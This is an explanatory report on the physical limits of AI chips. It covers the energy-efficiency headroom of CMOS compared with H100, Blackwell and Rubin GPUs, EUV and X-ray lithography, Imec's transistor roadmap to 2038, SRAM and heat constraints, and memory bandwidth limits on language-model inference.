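The paper leaves leakage out of its total. With older, flat transistors that leak 10 nanoamperes each, a chip the size of an H100 would waste 520 watts. Fin-shaped transistors, which became common in the 2010s, leak so little that the same chip would waste about 0.01 watts. That is a good reason to ignore leakage at today's voltages, but a weaker one at 0.1 volts. If a transistor that is switched on carries only 50 times the leakage current that the paper considers achievable, even the shortest wire in the model would take at least 300 H100 clock cycles to charge. Such a chip would need hundreds of times as much silicon to reach the same speed, so its owner would spend far more on chips while saving on electricity.

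### From the ranges to a limit

At the geometric centre of each range, the two parts come out almost equal:

transistors: 1.7 × 10^-19 × 300 = 5.2 × 10^-17 joules

wires: 6.3 × 10^-11 × 4.9 × 10^-8 × 300 × 0.245² = 5.5 × 10^-17 joules

Together they add up to 1.07 × 10^-16 joules per operation, or 9.3 × 10^15 operations per joule. Ho and colleagues report about half as many, 4.7 × 10^15. Their simulation repeatedly drew each quantity at random from its range, and they took the geometric mean of the results. This mean falls below the central value because the larger energy dominates the sum. If the wires use ten times more energy than the central value, the total rises 5.5-fold, but if they use ten times less, the total falls by less than half. With all quantities varying independently, this effect alone lowers the mean to about 5 × 10^15. The simulation also allows for unknown correlations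 between capacitance, length and voltage, which widen the spread of the wire energy and lower the mean a little more.

The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five in either direction. If the distribution is roughly bell-shaped, the true limit has a two-thirds chance of lying between 9 × 10^14 and 2.4 × 10^16.

The paper's range for wires alone, 1.5 × 10^13 to 1.3 × 10^18 operations per joule, is wrong. Its own formula and inputs give 2.4 × 10^13 to 1.3 × 10^19. Both printed numbers match the formula if the voltage is not squared, which makes a tenfold difference at 0.1 volts. The error probably did not affect the main result of 4.7 × 10^15, because the simulation would have produced only about half that without the square, and Ho and colleagues use the correct 10^19 when they discuss leakage.

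However, no chip could work at the corrected upper end. It implies an energy of 2.5 × 10^-21 joules per wire, which is below the Landauer limit, and a charge of less than one-fifth of an electron. The transistors alone also limit the efficiency to 1.1 × 10^18, far below that upper end.

### Testing the 200-fold headroom

The H100 has no 4-bit hardware, so Ho and colleagues had to convert their limit to 16 bits. A simple multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so its size grows with the square of the number of bits. If energy grows the same way, a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, which lowers the limit to 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule. The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule, which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement. In a summary of the paper, Ho and colleagues give a wider range of 50 to 1,000 times.

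Newer chips do 4-bit arithmetic directly, so the conversion is unnecessary for them. Nvidia rates its Blackwell GPU at up to 1,200 watts and the later Blackwell Ultra at up to 1,400. Rubin, the next generation, went into full production in 2026, but its power is less certain. MUFG's *AI Data Center Infrastructure* (2026) lists it at 2,300 watts. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* gives the same number, up from the 1,800 that Nvidia first announced, but attributes it to an unofficial source. The speeds in the table exclude any gain from skipping zeros.

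| Chip and format | Speed (10^15 operations per second) | Maximum power (watts) | Operations per joule | Headroom to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 0.99 | 700 | 1.4 × 10^12 | 210 |
| H100, 8-bit | 2 | 700 | 2.9 × 10^12 | 410 |
| Blackwell, 4-bit | 10 | 1,200 | 8.3 × 10^12 | 560 |
| Blackwell Ultra, 4-bit | 15 | 1,400 | 1.1 × 10^13 | 440 |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 35 | 2,300 | 1.5 × 10^13 | 310 |
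| Rubin, 8-bit | 17.5 | 2,300 | 7.6 × 10^12 | 150 |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 4 | 2,300 | 1.7 × 10^12 | 170 |

Rubin's 4-bit arithmetic could still become about 310 times more efficient, or 240 times if the chip draws 1,800 watts. Both figures are higher than the H100's 207, even though Rubin is four years newer, because the square rule implies that the H100 would perform 2.3 × 10^13 four-bit operations per joule, more than Rubin actually delivers.

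Actual chips gain less from short numbers than the rule predicts. Going from 16 bits to 8 doubles the H100's speed instead of quadrupling it, and going from 16 bits to 4 makes Rubin 8.75 times faster instead of 16 times. One reason is that only the multipliers shrink with the square of the bit width. Tensor Cores add up the products in longer formats, and the control circuits stay the same. Rubin's low 16-bit speed may also reflect a decision to devote little silicon to that format, so comparing formats on one chip is an imperfect test of the rule. If energy were proportional to the number of bits rather than to its square, the H100's headroom would have been about 830.

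A second problem is that the model leaves out most of the energy used by memory, while the 700 watts of an H100 include it. Ho and colleagues estimate that a 16-bit operation takes about 1.5 × 10^-13 joules, roughly a fifth of what the chip uses per operation. The energy efficiency of arithmetic could improve from there by a factor of about 44. The remaining factor of nearly five would require eliminating almost all the other energy the chip uses. That would be difficult, because reading a single bit from DRAM takes around 5 × 10^-12 joules, more than 30 times as much as the arithmetic.

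Cooling and networking add little to the gap. Nvidia specifies a 100-megawatt data center with 40,000 Rubin GPUs and 1.4 × 10^21 four-bit operations per second. The whole site therefore performs 1.4 × 10^13 operations per joule, nearly the same as the chip alone. The site's power comes to only 2,500 watts per GPU, including cooling and networking, so the GPUs probably don't all draw 2,300 watts at once. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that Nvidia expects better power management to fit up to 40% more GPUs under the same power limit.

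The headroom in the table ranges from 150 to 560, well within the factor-of-five uncertainty around the original estimate of 207. If the model's assumptions about wires hold, a reasonable estimate of the headroom is a few hundred, give or take a factor of five.

### Why other estimates differ

Frank and Edwards are much more pessimistic. They estimate that individual conventional CMOS devices are only about a factor of 10 from their limit. About a factor of 2 remains on the IRDS roadmap, and perhaps another factor of 4 before thermal noise becomes a problem. By their account, a working gate needs 30 to 40 times more energy than its transistors alone, because it has to charge wires and drive other gates. At the centre of Ho and colleagues' ranges, the wires only double the energy.

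Most of the disagreement is about how much the energy needed to charge wires can fall. Charging a 240-nanometre wire at 0.7 volts takes 2.4 × 10^-17 joules today. At the centre of Ho and colleagues' ranges, charging a wire takes 127 times less energy, with a factor of 8.2 from lower voltage, 4.9 from shorter wires and 3.2 from lower capacitance. But the IRDS forecasts no reduction in capacitance over 15 years and only slightly shorter wires. If its forecasts are right, lowering the voltage to 0.245 volts would cut the energy of a wire by a factor of only 10, which agrees with Frank and Edwards.

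For the next decade or so, Frank and Edwards' estimate is the better guide to what transistors will contribute, because nobody has a plan for manufacturing the wires in Ho and colleagues' central case. But it isn't a limit on whole computers. Frank and Edwards also compared ASCI Red and Frontier, the world's fastest supercomputers in 1997 and 2022. Frontier does about 41,600 times as much calculation per joule. Better devices account for a factor of 200, and better system design accounts for another factor of 208.

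They also point out that energy limits how much of the silicon is usable. By 2037, the roadmap would allow about 14.6 times more throughput from the same area, but energy efficiency would only double. A 700-watt chip would then produce around 5,600 watts of heat. If the cooling stayed the same, the clock would have to slow by a factor of about 7, so throughput would only double and buyers would be paying for transistors they could not run at full speed.

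Jacob Cannell, who has written about the efficiency of brains and computers, estimates that a low-precision operation needs at least about 10^-15 joules in practice. A 4-bit operation takes 66 times that much energy on Rubin, 93 times on Blackwell Ultra and 120 times on Blackwell. In his summary of the argument, included in the forum post *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, he treats a wire as a row of computing elements, each a few nanometres long, that only pass a bit along. Each element has to dissipate a multiple of the Landauer limit to overcome thermal noise.

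On this view, the energy of a wire depends on its length, and lowering the voltage cannot reduce it indefinitely. Suppose, for illustration, that each nanometre uses 10 kT. The 49-nanometre wires in Ho and colleagues' central case would then use about ten times more energy than they assume, and the limit would drop to 1.5 × 10^15 operations per joule, close to Cannell's figure. Present-day wires use about 24 kT per nanometre, so Cannell's view fits current hardware. However, the formula for capacitance sets no such minimum. A wire does not have to store a separate bit in every few nanometres, and in Ho and colleagues' central case it uses only about 0.9 kT per nanometre. No commercial AI chip runs at voltages low enough to settle the question.

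Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) gives by far the highest estimate. For improvements within CMOS, it adopts the 200-fold figure from Ho and colleagues. Beyond CMOS, it starts from the Landauer limit, which allows about 3 × 10^20 bit erasures per joule. An 8-bit operation turns two 8-bit numbers into one, so it must erase at least 8 bits, which the paper rounds up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. That gives 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, about 6.5 orders of magnitude above the paper's figure of 10^13 for current chips.

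This calculation includes no margin for reliability. If each erasure takes 10 to 100 times the energy of the Landauer limit, the 6.5 orders of magnitude shrink by one to two. The calculation also assumes only ten erasures per operation, which is very low for a circuit of hundreds of transistors in which nearly every gate discards information. Ho and colleagues assume 300 switches per operation in their central case, for numbers half as long. Forethought calls its work a rough research note, and its figure is best read as an upper limit for any machine that erases bits, whatever it is made of.

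### How fast efficiency is improving

Koomey, in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, reports that the energy efficiency of computing doubled every 1.6 years from the beginning of the computer age, a trend now known as Koomey's law. For the years after 2000 alone, he found a doubling time of 2.6 years, a slowdown from 54% to 31% annual growth.

Switching energy began to fall more slowly mainly because Dennard scaling ended. Shrinking a transistor by a factor *k* cuts its capacitance by *k*. When voltage still fell in step with size, a shrink therefore cut the switching energy (capacitance × voltage²) by *k*³. With the voltage fixed, the energy falls only by *k*. Halving a transistor's area used to cut its switching energy by a factor of 2.8 and now cuts it by a factor of 1.4. Shape of Code also attributes the slowdown to voltage, which designers found difficult to bring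 below 1 volt.

The energy efficiency of AI chips has improved about as fast as this slower trend, or somewhat faster. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that efficiency doubled every 3.0 years for GPUs used in machine learning and every 2.7 years for GPUs in general. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), which covered only the most efficient GPUs and TPUs, found a doubling every two years.

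Since then, progress has depended on the number format. From the H100 in 2022 to Rubin in 2026, 8-bit efficiency rose by a factor of 2.7, or 28% a year. 16-bit efficiency rose by only 23% over the four years, and Rubin is less efficient in this format than Meta's MTIA accelerator, which Epoch AI listed in 2024 at up to 2.1 × 10^12 operations per joule. Counting the change from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers, efficiency rose by a factor of 5.3, or about 52% a year. Efficiency in a fixed format is therefore improving more slowly than the 40% trend, and shorter numbers have made up the difference. Developers cannot shorten numbers many more times, because 4-bit numbers have few bits left to remove.

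Useful work per joule can still grow faster than arithmetic per joule. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, compared early results from Rubin systems with Blackwell Ultra systems running the language model DeepSeek R1. Rubin produced about twice as much text per megawatt when each user received up to 100 tokens (pieces of words) per second, and about four times as much at around 200, though its 4-bit arithmetic is only 1.4 times more efficient. Faster memory probably explains much of the difference, because a chip generating text spends much of its time waiting for data. The cloud company CoreWeave supplied the results, which come from an engineering sample.

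A 310-fold headroom would last about 23 years at an improvement rate of 28% a year, and about 17 years at 40%. A tenfold headroom, counted from 2022, would run out between 2029 and 2032 if better devices had to supply all of the improvement.

At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar of electricity buys about 5.5 × 10^20 four-bit operations on Rubin. At Ho and colleagues' limit, it would buy 1.7 × 10^23. Unless electricity gets cheaper, no conventional chip could exceed that per dollar, even if the hardware were free. The world's energy supply is a much looser constraint. Ho and colleagues calculate that a year of global energy use could power about 10^35 sixteen-bit operations at their limit, roughly 10 billion times the computation used to train GPT-4.

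## How much smaller transistors can still get

If manufacturers keep to the plans of the research centre Imec, logic circuits will shrink to just under a third of their present area by 2038. If density doubled every two years, as in Moore's law, they would shrink to a sixty-fourth. Chip makers can still print finer patterns, though at rising cost. They find it harder to move neighbouring transistors closer together without making them run slower or leak more current, so most of the planned gain comes from rearranging and stacking transistors.

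### Printing with extreme ultraviolet light

Chip makers print circuits by lithography. A machine shines light onto a mask that carries the pattern of one layer of the chip and projects a smaller image of that pattern onto a wafer. The wafer is coated with resist, a material that changes chemically where light hits it. A developer washes away part of the resist, and etching cuts the remaining pattern into the material below. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines.

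ASML's *CD = k1 • λ / NA* gives the formula for the smallest feature that a machine can print:

resolution = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture (NA) measures how wide a cone of light the machine's mirrors gather. Fine patterns send light out at wide angles, and the detail is lost if the mirrors miss that light. The factor k1 depends on the mask, the resist and the rest of the process, and cannot go below 0.25. ASML rates the resolution of its two generations of EUV machines at 13 and 8 nanometres, and both figures correspond to a k1 of about 0.32.

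| Numerical aperture | Resolution at k1 = 0.32 | Resolution at k1 = 0.25 | Price per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 13.1 nm | 10.2 nm | $180 million |
| 0.55 (High-NA) | 7.9 nm | 6.1 nm | $380 million |
| 0.75 (Hyper-NA) | 5.8 nm | 4.5 nm | $720 million (estimate) |

The prices come from Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. Nobody has built a Hyper-NA machine yet.

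Resolution is the width of one line. Lines need gaps of about the same width, so the pitch (the distance from one line to the next) is at least twice the resolution, or 16 nanometres for High-NA. Imec printed lines at that pitch in resist in 2024. Working wires are harder to make because the pattern also has to survive etching. Imec's *High NA EUV lithography* reports metal lines at pitches of 20 and 18 nanometres in 2025.

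### What a larger aperture costs

A chip maker can also print fine lines with an older machine by splitting the pattern between several masks and exposing the wafer once for each, so High-NA has to compete on cost. More Than Moore's *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon* (2026) cites an estimate that one High-NA exposure costs about 2.5 times as much as one at 0.33 NA. Using one High-NA exposure in place of two at 0.33 NA would then cost 25% more, while replacing three would save 17% and replacing four would save 38%. According to Imec, the finest metal layers on the next two nodes would need three or four masks at 0.33 NA, so High-NA should save money on those layers and on few others.

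Intel was the first chipmaker to adopt High-NA. In July 2026, ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) reported that Intel was using it for some layers of a laptop processor, with yields matching those of the older machines. TSMC plans to do without High-NA on its next two nodes, A16 and A14.

High-NA optics pose an extra problem for AI chips because they halve the area that one exposure covers, from 858 to 429 square millimetres. Each logic die of Nvidia's B200 measures about 800 square millimetres, so designers would have to use smaller dies or stitch two exposures together in the middle of a die. Intel already offers stitching. According to ASML (2026), Intel and ASML are also working toward masks twice as large, which would reduce the need for stitching.

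A larger aperture also makes the image harder to keep in focus. *Optical Lithography* gives the depth of focus as k2 × wavelength ÷ NA², where k2 is another process factor. The formula is exact only for small apertures, but it implies that the depth of focus is about 2.8 times smaller in a High-NA machine than in a 0.33 NA machine, and about 5.2 times smaller in a Hyper-NA machine. The resist has to be thin enough to stay in focus, and thin resist absorbs less light.

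This matters because light arrives as separate photons, and their number varies randomly. ASML quotes the speed of its current High-NA machine at a dose of 50 millijoules per square centimetre, which is about 2,200 EUV photons on a square 8 nanometres wide. If the resist absorbs a fifth of them, or about 430, the number absorbed typically varies by 5% between squares. Among a billion such squares, about a hundred would absorb at least 24% less light than average, and any of these could leave a broken wire or a missing contact. A higher dose reduces the risk but slows the machine and raises the cost of each wafer.

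Hyper-NA makes these problems worse and adds others. At such steep angles, light of one polarization cancels out and ruins the contrast, so the machine would need polarizers that block part of the light. Electrons that the photons knock loose also travel about 2 nanometres through the resist, which blurs the pattern however good the optics are. Jos Benschop of ASML told a 2026 conference that the industry will probably need the next increase in aperture by the second half of the 2030s, according to Malik's *The Future Of EUV*.

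ASML is also making its 0.33 NA machines faster. It aims for at least 400 wafers an hour in the early 2030s, up from about 220 today, which would lower the cost of printing without making transistors smaller.

### X-rays and free-electron lasers

Shortening the wavelength would also improve resolution. At a wavelength of 6.7 nanometres, an aperture of 0.33 and a k1 of 0.32 would give a resolution of 6.5 nanometres, finer than High-NA's. But each photon would carry twice as much energy, so the same dose would contain half as many photons and the random variation would grow by 41%. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University have developed resist chemistry for this range, but 3DTested's *Beyond EUV chipmaking tech pushes soft X-ray lithography closer to challenging Hyper-NA* reports that they are years away from even an experimental machine.

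Substrate, an American start-up, has already printed patterns with X-rays from a particle accelerator. *How to Kill 2 Monopolies with 1 Tool* (Patel, Koch and colleagues, 2025) examines the images it has published. The lines are 12 nanometres wide and the gaps between them are 24, so the pitch is 36 nanometres. Upcoming nodes need a pitch of 20 to 22 nanometres, though Substrate may not have been aiming for the smallest pitch possible. It aligns layers to within 1.6 nanometres, compared with about 0.9 for ASML's latest machines.

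Substrate says it will halve the cost of advanced wafers. Patel and colleagues' model gives a saving of 25%, even with the most favourable assumptions. They work for SemiAnalysis, which has advised or worked with Substrate since 2022, although they did not have access to its confidential information. They consider Substrate's images impressive but think production could start around the end of the decade at the earliest. heise's *Chip lithography with X-rays aims to challenge ASML and TSMC* notes that Substrate has not disclosed its wavelength.

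Logic dies account for less than 4% of spending on AI chips, so cheaper wafers would do little to lower the chips' price.

xLight, another American company, wants to replace only the light source. Today's EUV machines make light by firing a laser at droplets of tin. A free-electron laser sends a beam of fast electrons through rows of magnets that make the electrons swerve and give off light. One such laser could supply up to 20 machines. At the present EUV wavelength it would make them faster or more reliable, but the features would stay the same size.

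No results exist yet, and xLight had not exposed a wafer when Patel and colleagues wrote in October 2025. In June 2026, NIST announced $150 million for a prototype (*Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS Incentives with xLight*, 2026). According to NIST, xLight plans to use the prototype from 2028, first with existing EUV machines, and also to study shorter wavelengths.

### Imec's roadmap to 2038

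Designers build logic from standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each perform a simple function. All the cells in a row have the same height, and their width is a multiple of the gate pitch (the spacing between gates). Gate pitch times cell height is therefore a good measure of how much area logic needs. Shilov lists both for each node on Imec's 2026 roadmap. The "A" in the node names stands for angstrom, a tenth of a nanometre.

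| Node | Expected year | Gate pitch (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Pitch × height (nm²) | Density (N2 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2026 | 48 | 132 | 6,336 | 1.0 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 | 115 | 5,175 | 1.2 |
| A10 | 2030–2031 | 42 | 98 | 4,116 | 1.5 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 | 80 | 3,360 | 1.9 |
| A5 | 2035–2036 | 42 | 64 | 2,688 | 2.4 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 | 50 | 1,950 | 3.2 |

Density rises by a factor of 3.2 in twelve years:

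doubling time = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln 3.25 = 7.1 years

That is growth of about 10% a year. The gate pitch contributes a factor of only 1.2 and does not change between A10 and A5. Each pitch has to fit a gate, a metal contact and the insulation between them. A shorter gate leaks more, a narrower contact has higher resistance, and thinner insulation raises the capacitance, so designers have little room to shrink any of them.

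Shorter cells contribute a factor of 2.6, mostly because fewer wires will run through them. Engineers measure cell height in tracks, each with room for one wire. An N2 cell has 6 tracks at a pitch of 22 nanometres, for a height of 132 nanometres. An A3 cell has 3 tracks of about 17 nanometres each, for a height of 50 nanometres. Halving the number of tracks doubles the density, and finer wires increase it by only another factor of 1.3.

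A wire pitch of 17 nanometres is close to the finest High-NA can print in one exposure. Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) gives a finer pitch of 12 to 16 nanometres for A3, which would require Hyper-NA or more than one mask.

Real chips can differ a lot from these numbers. Intel's 18A, which Shilov treats as equivalent to N2, has a gate pitch of 50 nanometres and a cell height of at least 160 nanometres, so its cells take up 26% more area than Imec's N2 cells. TSMC's N3 already has a gate pitch of 45 nanometres, and the pitch would shrink by only 13% from there to A3.

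### Nanosheets, stacked transistors and atom-thin channels

The current in a transistor flows through a strip called the channel. The more of the channel the gate surrounds, the better it can stop the current, and the shorter the channel can be. In the fin-shaped transistors of the 2010s, the gate covers three sides of an upright fin. In a nanosheet transistor, it surrounds several thin horizontal sheets on all four sides. Manufacturers mass-produce nanosheet transistors at the N2 and 18A nodes, and Imec expects the design to remain in use until about A10.

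The next step is to stack transistors. CMOS logic needs two types: n-type transistors, which conduct when the gate voltage is high, and p-type transistors, which conduct when it is low. They now sit side by side with a gap between them. A complementary field-effect transistor (CFET) places one on top of the other, so the gap no longer takes up chip area. Always Be Curious reports that Intel's experiments with CFETs reduced the area of logic circuits by 30 to 50%.

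Imec has built working pairs of stacked transistors, but they are far from ready for production. Imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies* describes a new way to contact the bottom transistor, which raised its current fivefold. The share of bottom transistors that worked rose from 45% to 85%. At 85%, a circuit with ten bottom transistors would have only a 20% chance of working. TSMC has gone further, with a test circuit of around 1,000 transistors, according to TrendForce's *imec Roadmap Extends to A3 by 2038* (2026), but an H100 chip has 80 billion.

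CFETs will probably not make circuits much faster. As cells shrink, the sheets get narrower and carry less current. Imec's *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs* describes simulations of a ring oscillator, a loop of 15 inverters whose frequency shows how fast the transistors switch. The researchers aimed only to keep the frequency constant from node to node. To match the frequency of an N2 nanosheet at A7, they had to reduce unwanted capacitance around the gate. At A5, they also had to change the shape of the gate and add an insulating wall. At A3, they needed a different crystal orientation for each type of transistor, which raised the current by up to 20%.

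CFETs also depend on backside power delivery. In most chips, power reaches the transistors from the front through 15 or more layers of wiring, where power wires take up space that signal wires could use. Intel's 18A delivers it from the back instead, which reduces losses and leaves more room for signal wires. Intel used the extra room to widen the pitch of its lowest metal layer to 32 nanometres, a one-time gain that makes the layer cheaper to print.

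Further ahead, the channel could be a single layer of a material such as molybdenum disulphide, about 0.6 nanometres thick. The gate can easily control a channel this thin. Silicon that thin conducts poorly because electrons scatter off its rough surfaces, but a layered crystal is naturally smooth. In 2020, researchers built a transistor with a fin one layer thick. Growing these layers over whole wafers and making good electrical contact with them are still research problems. Imec puts CFETs with atom-thin channels at the end of its roadmap, around 2041. The commercial effort is also small. Evertiq's *Nexstrom raises $12M to commercialize wafer-scale 2D chip platform* (2026) reports a funding round worth about 3% of the price of one High-NA machine.

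### Why SRAM shrinks more slowly

The density figures in the table apply only to logic. AI chips also devote a lot of area to SRAM, the fast memory on the logic die. An SRAM cell stores one bit in six transistors. TSMC's densest SRAM cell did not shrink between N5 and N3E, a later version of N3. It measured 0.021 square micrometres on both.

SRAM is harder to shrink than logic partly because designers have fewer ways to simplify its cell. They can shrink a logic cell by removing tracks or using fewer fins per transistor, but the densest SRAM cells already use the smallest transistors available, in a layout that engineers have refined for decades.

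Random variation is the other reason. No two transistors switch at exactly the same voltage, and the spread grows as they shrink, by about 41% when the channel area halves. An unusual transistor in a logic gate often just makes it switch a little late, but a mismatch between the two inverters in an SRAM cell can erase the bit. A 50-megabyte memory has 400 million cells, so to avoid even one failure, each cell has to tolerate variations of nearly six standard deviations. Spare cells can replace some of the bad ones, but they take up area as well.

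SRAM can cancel much of the gain from denser logic. If SRAM fills a third of a chip and does not shrink while the logic becomes 3.2 times denser, the same circuits still need 54% of their original area, so overall density rises by a factor of about 1.85.

Stacking transistors may shrink SRAM somewhat, since its cells contain both n-type and p-type transistors. Imec's broader plan is to move much of the memory off the most advanced silicon and onto separate layers made with cheaper or more suitable processes. For memory in the base beneath the chips, Always Be Curious reports a target of 300 megabits per square millimetre in 2041, up from about 40 today, partly by building DRAM into that base.

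### Heat limits density and stacking

Since Dennard scaling ended, denser chips have run hotter unless each switch uses less energy:

power per area = transistors per area × energy per switch × switches per second

Nvidia's Blackwell GPU draws up to 1,200 watts across about 1,600 square millimetres of logic, or 0.75 watts per square millimetre. If the same area held 3.2 times as many transistors and the energy per switch only halved, in line with the industry forecast that Frank and Edwards used, the chip would draw about 1,950 watts. With today's cooling, it would have to run 38% slower.

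Better cooling can avoid the slowdown. Rubin, which also has two large logic dies, reportedly draws up to 2,300 watts. But cooling doesn't lower the electricity bill. If the energy per switch only halves, so does the electricity used per operation, however many transistors fit on the chip.

Stacked layers of logic are harder to cool. The temperature difference between a chip and its coolant is proportional to the heat released per unit area and to the thermal resistance between them. Two active layers release twice the heat from the same area, and heat from the layer farther from the coolant has to pass through the nearer one. If that raises the average resistance by 20%, a chip that ran 50 °C above its coolant with one layer would run 120 °C above it with two, and would soon fail. Memory is easier to stack because most of its cells are idle at any moment.

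Stacking circuits shortens the distance signals travel. It helps much less with cost, since a second layer of logic usually means processing a second wafer. Density estimates that count stacked layers can therefore make the gains in price-performance look larger than they would be. A 2021 analysis by the blogger Veedrac, for example, estimated that transistor density could improve 20- to 100-fold, with the upper end depending on whether chip makers can stack dies without losing much to wiring and power.

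### A forecast from 2022

Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu made a well-known attempt to predict where miniaturization ends. They fitted a model to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, which Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* describes in full:

log10(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.92 × log10(number of cores) − 0.40 × log10(process size)

The forecast extended the trends in process size and number of cores until each reached a limit. For process size, the hard limit was about 0.7 nanometres, close to the fin width of an atom-thin transistor from 2020. For cores, the limit was the smallest number of transistors that could make up a useful core, estimated from past GPUs. The median dates for reaching the two limits were 2030 and 2033. After that, performance would stay flat at 10^14 to 10^15 32-bit operations per second without Tensor Cores.

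The forecast's weak point is its use of process size, which is only the name of the node. On Imec's roadmap, the "0.7 nm" node is A7, due in 2033, but its gate pitch is 42 nanometres, 60 times the name. Plans continue past A7 to A3 and beyond. The forecast date is still reasonable, because the gate pitch stops shrinking around 2030.

Newer chips have already entered the forecast range. An H100 performs about 6.7 × 10^13 of these 32-bit operations per second, and Rubin about 1.3 × 10^14. Rubin uses two logic dies, so the speed per die has hardly changed in four years. Rubin's Tensor Cores perform 4 × 10^15 operations per second at 16 bits, four times the top of the range. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu left out Tensor Cores, where most of the progress for AI has taken place.

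They also converted their limit into 10^22 to 10^23 operations per dollar, which is far too high. A chip that performs 10^14 operations per second performs about 10^22 in three years, so the figure is per GPU rather than per dollar. At the H100's price of $26,000, the limit is 3.6 × 10^17 to 3.6 × 10^18 operations per dollar, or 1.5 to 15 times what an H100 delivers in the same format.

Imec's roadmap implies a similar range. If Rubin's 32-bit speed rose only in proportion to logic density, a GPU with the same area of silicon would reach about 4 × 10^14 operations per second in 2038.

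## Memory bandwidth and the cost of memory

When a language model writes text for one user, an AI chip can spend more than 99% of its time fetching numbers from memory and the rest calculating with them. Serving many users at once uses more of the chip's arithmetic capacity, but it slows each user's text and fills up the memory. Since 2022, chip designers have increased memory bandwidth about as fast as arithmetic speed by fitting more and faster high-bandwidth memory (HBM). This has required them to spend more, because HBM has become more expensive per gigabyte.

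### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program performs for each byte (8 bits) it moves between memory and the arithmetic units. It determines how fast the program can run:

speed = the smaller of peak speed and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

Engineers call this the roofline rule because a graph of speed against intensity slopes upward and then goes flat. It flattens where intensity equals the chip's peak speed divided by its bandwidth. Nvidia's B200 performs 9 × 10^15 four-bit operations and moves 8 × 10^12 bytes each second, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. A program therefore needs at least 1,125 operations per byte to reach the chip's peak speed. At 100 operations per byte, it runs at 9% of the peak, and adding arithmetic units would not make it faster.

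Language models work in two phases with very different intensities. In prefill, the chip processes all the tokens in the user's prompt at once. It reads each weight (one of the numbers the model learned in training) and uses it for thousands of tokens. In decode, the chip generates the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before. Ma and Patterson (2026) explain in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that arithmetic often limits prefill, while memory limits decode.

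### One user and a hundred users on a B200

Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, released in 2024, is a simple example because it uses all 70 billion of its weights for every token. At 4 bits each, the weights take up 35 of the B200's 180 gigabytes of memory. For each token, the chip multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a running total, which comes to 140 billion operations.

The chip also has to read the attention cache, a record of the earlier tokens that the model consults when it generates a new one. For each earlier token, every one of Llama's 80 layers stores 8 "keys" and 8 "values" of 128 numbers each. At one byte per number:

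cache per token = 80 × (8 + 8) × 128 = 164 kilobytes

An 8,000-token conversation needs 1.3 gigabytes of cache, and using that cache adds 21 billion operations for each new token. Each step in the table produces one token per user.

| | One user | 100 users |
|---|---|---|
| Weights read per step | 35 GB | 35 GB |
| Attention cache read per step | 1.3 GB | 131 GB |
| Time to read both | 4.5 ms | 20.8 ms |
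| Time for the arithmetic | 0.02 ms | 2.0 ms |
| Operations per byte | 4.4 | 97 |
| Tokens per second for each user | 220 | 48 |
| Tokens per second in total | 220 | 4,800 |

The chip reads the weights once per step however many users it serves, so a hundred users get 22 times as many tokens in total as one. But it must also read a separate cache for each user, so even with unlimited users, the intensity would level off at about 123 operations per byte, far below the 1,125 the B200 needs to keep its arithmetic units busy. The memory would be full at 110 users. Even with a hundred users, the arithmetic units sit idle about 90% of the time.

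Newer models have much smaller caches. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) analyzes Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion weights that compresses its cache to about 33 kilobytes per token, a fifth of Llama's. On a rack of 72 GB200 chips, bandwidth still limits decode at every batch size (the number of users served together), but the rack can use its idle arithmetic capacity to start on other users' prompts. With 8,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers, arithmetic becomes the overall limit at around 870 users. With 25,000-token prompts, it becomes the limit at around 130 users, because the arithmetic for attention grows with the square of the prompt's length.

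Software can also let a chip generate more tokens each time it reads the model's weights. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that this triples decoding speed at a given batch size, as long as bandwidth is the limit.

Actual systems fall short of these ceilings. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5 and found that the chips reached about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed but only 30% of their peak bandwidth. The bandwidth figure includes time lost passing data between chips, which Epoch's model does not count separately. These corrections lower the estimate for the rack from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens per second.

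The cost of a token also depends on how quickly the user wants it. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports two results that MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group, published for Nvidia's Vera Rubin system in November 2026. With five requests at once, each user received 161 tokens per second and the system produced 804 in total. With 1,536 requests at once, each user received 32 tokens per second and the system produced 48,929. If both tests used the same number of chips, the five-request test used about 61 times as much hardware time per token.

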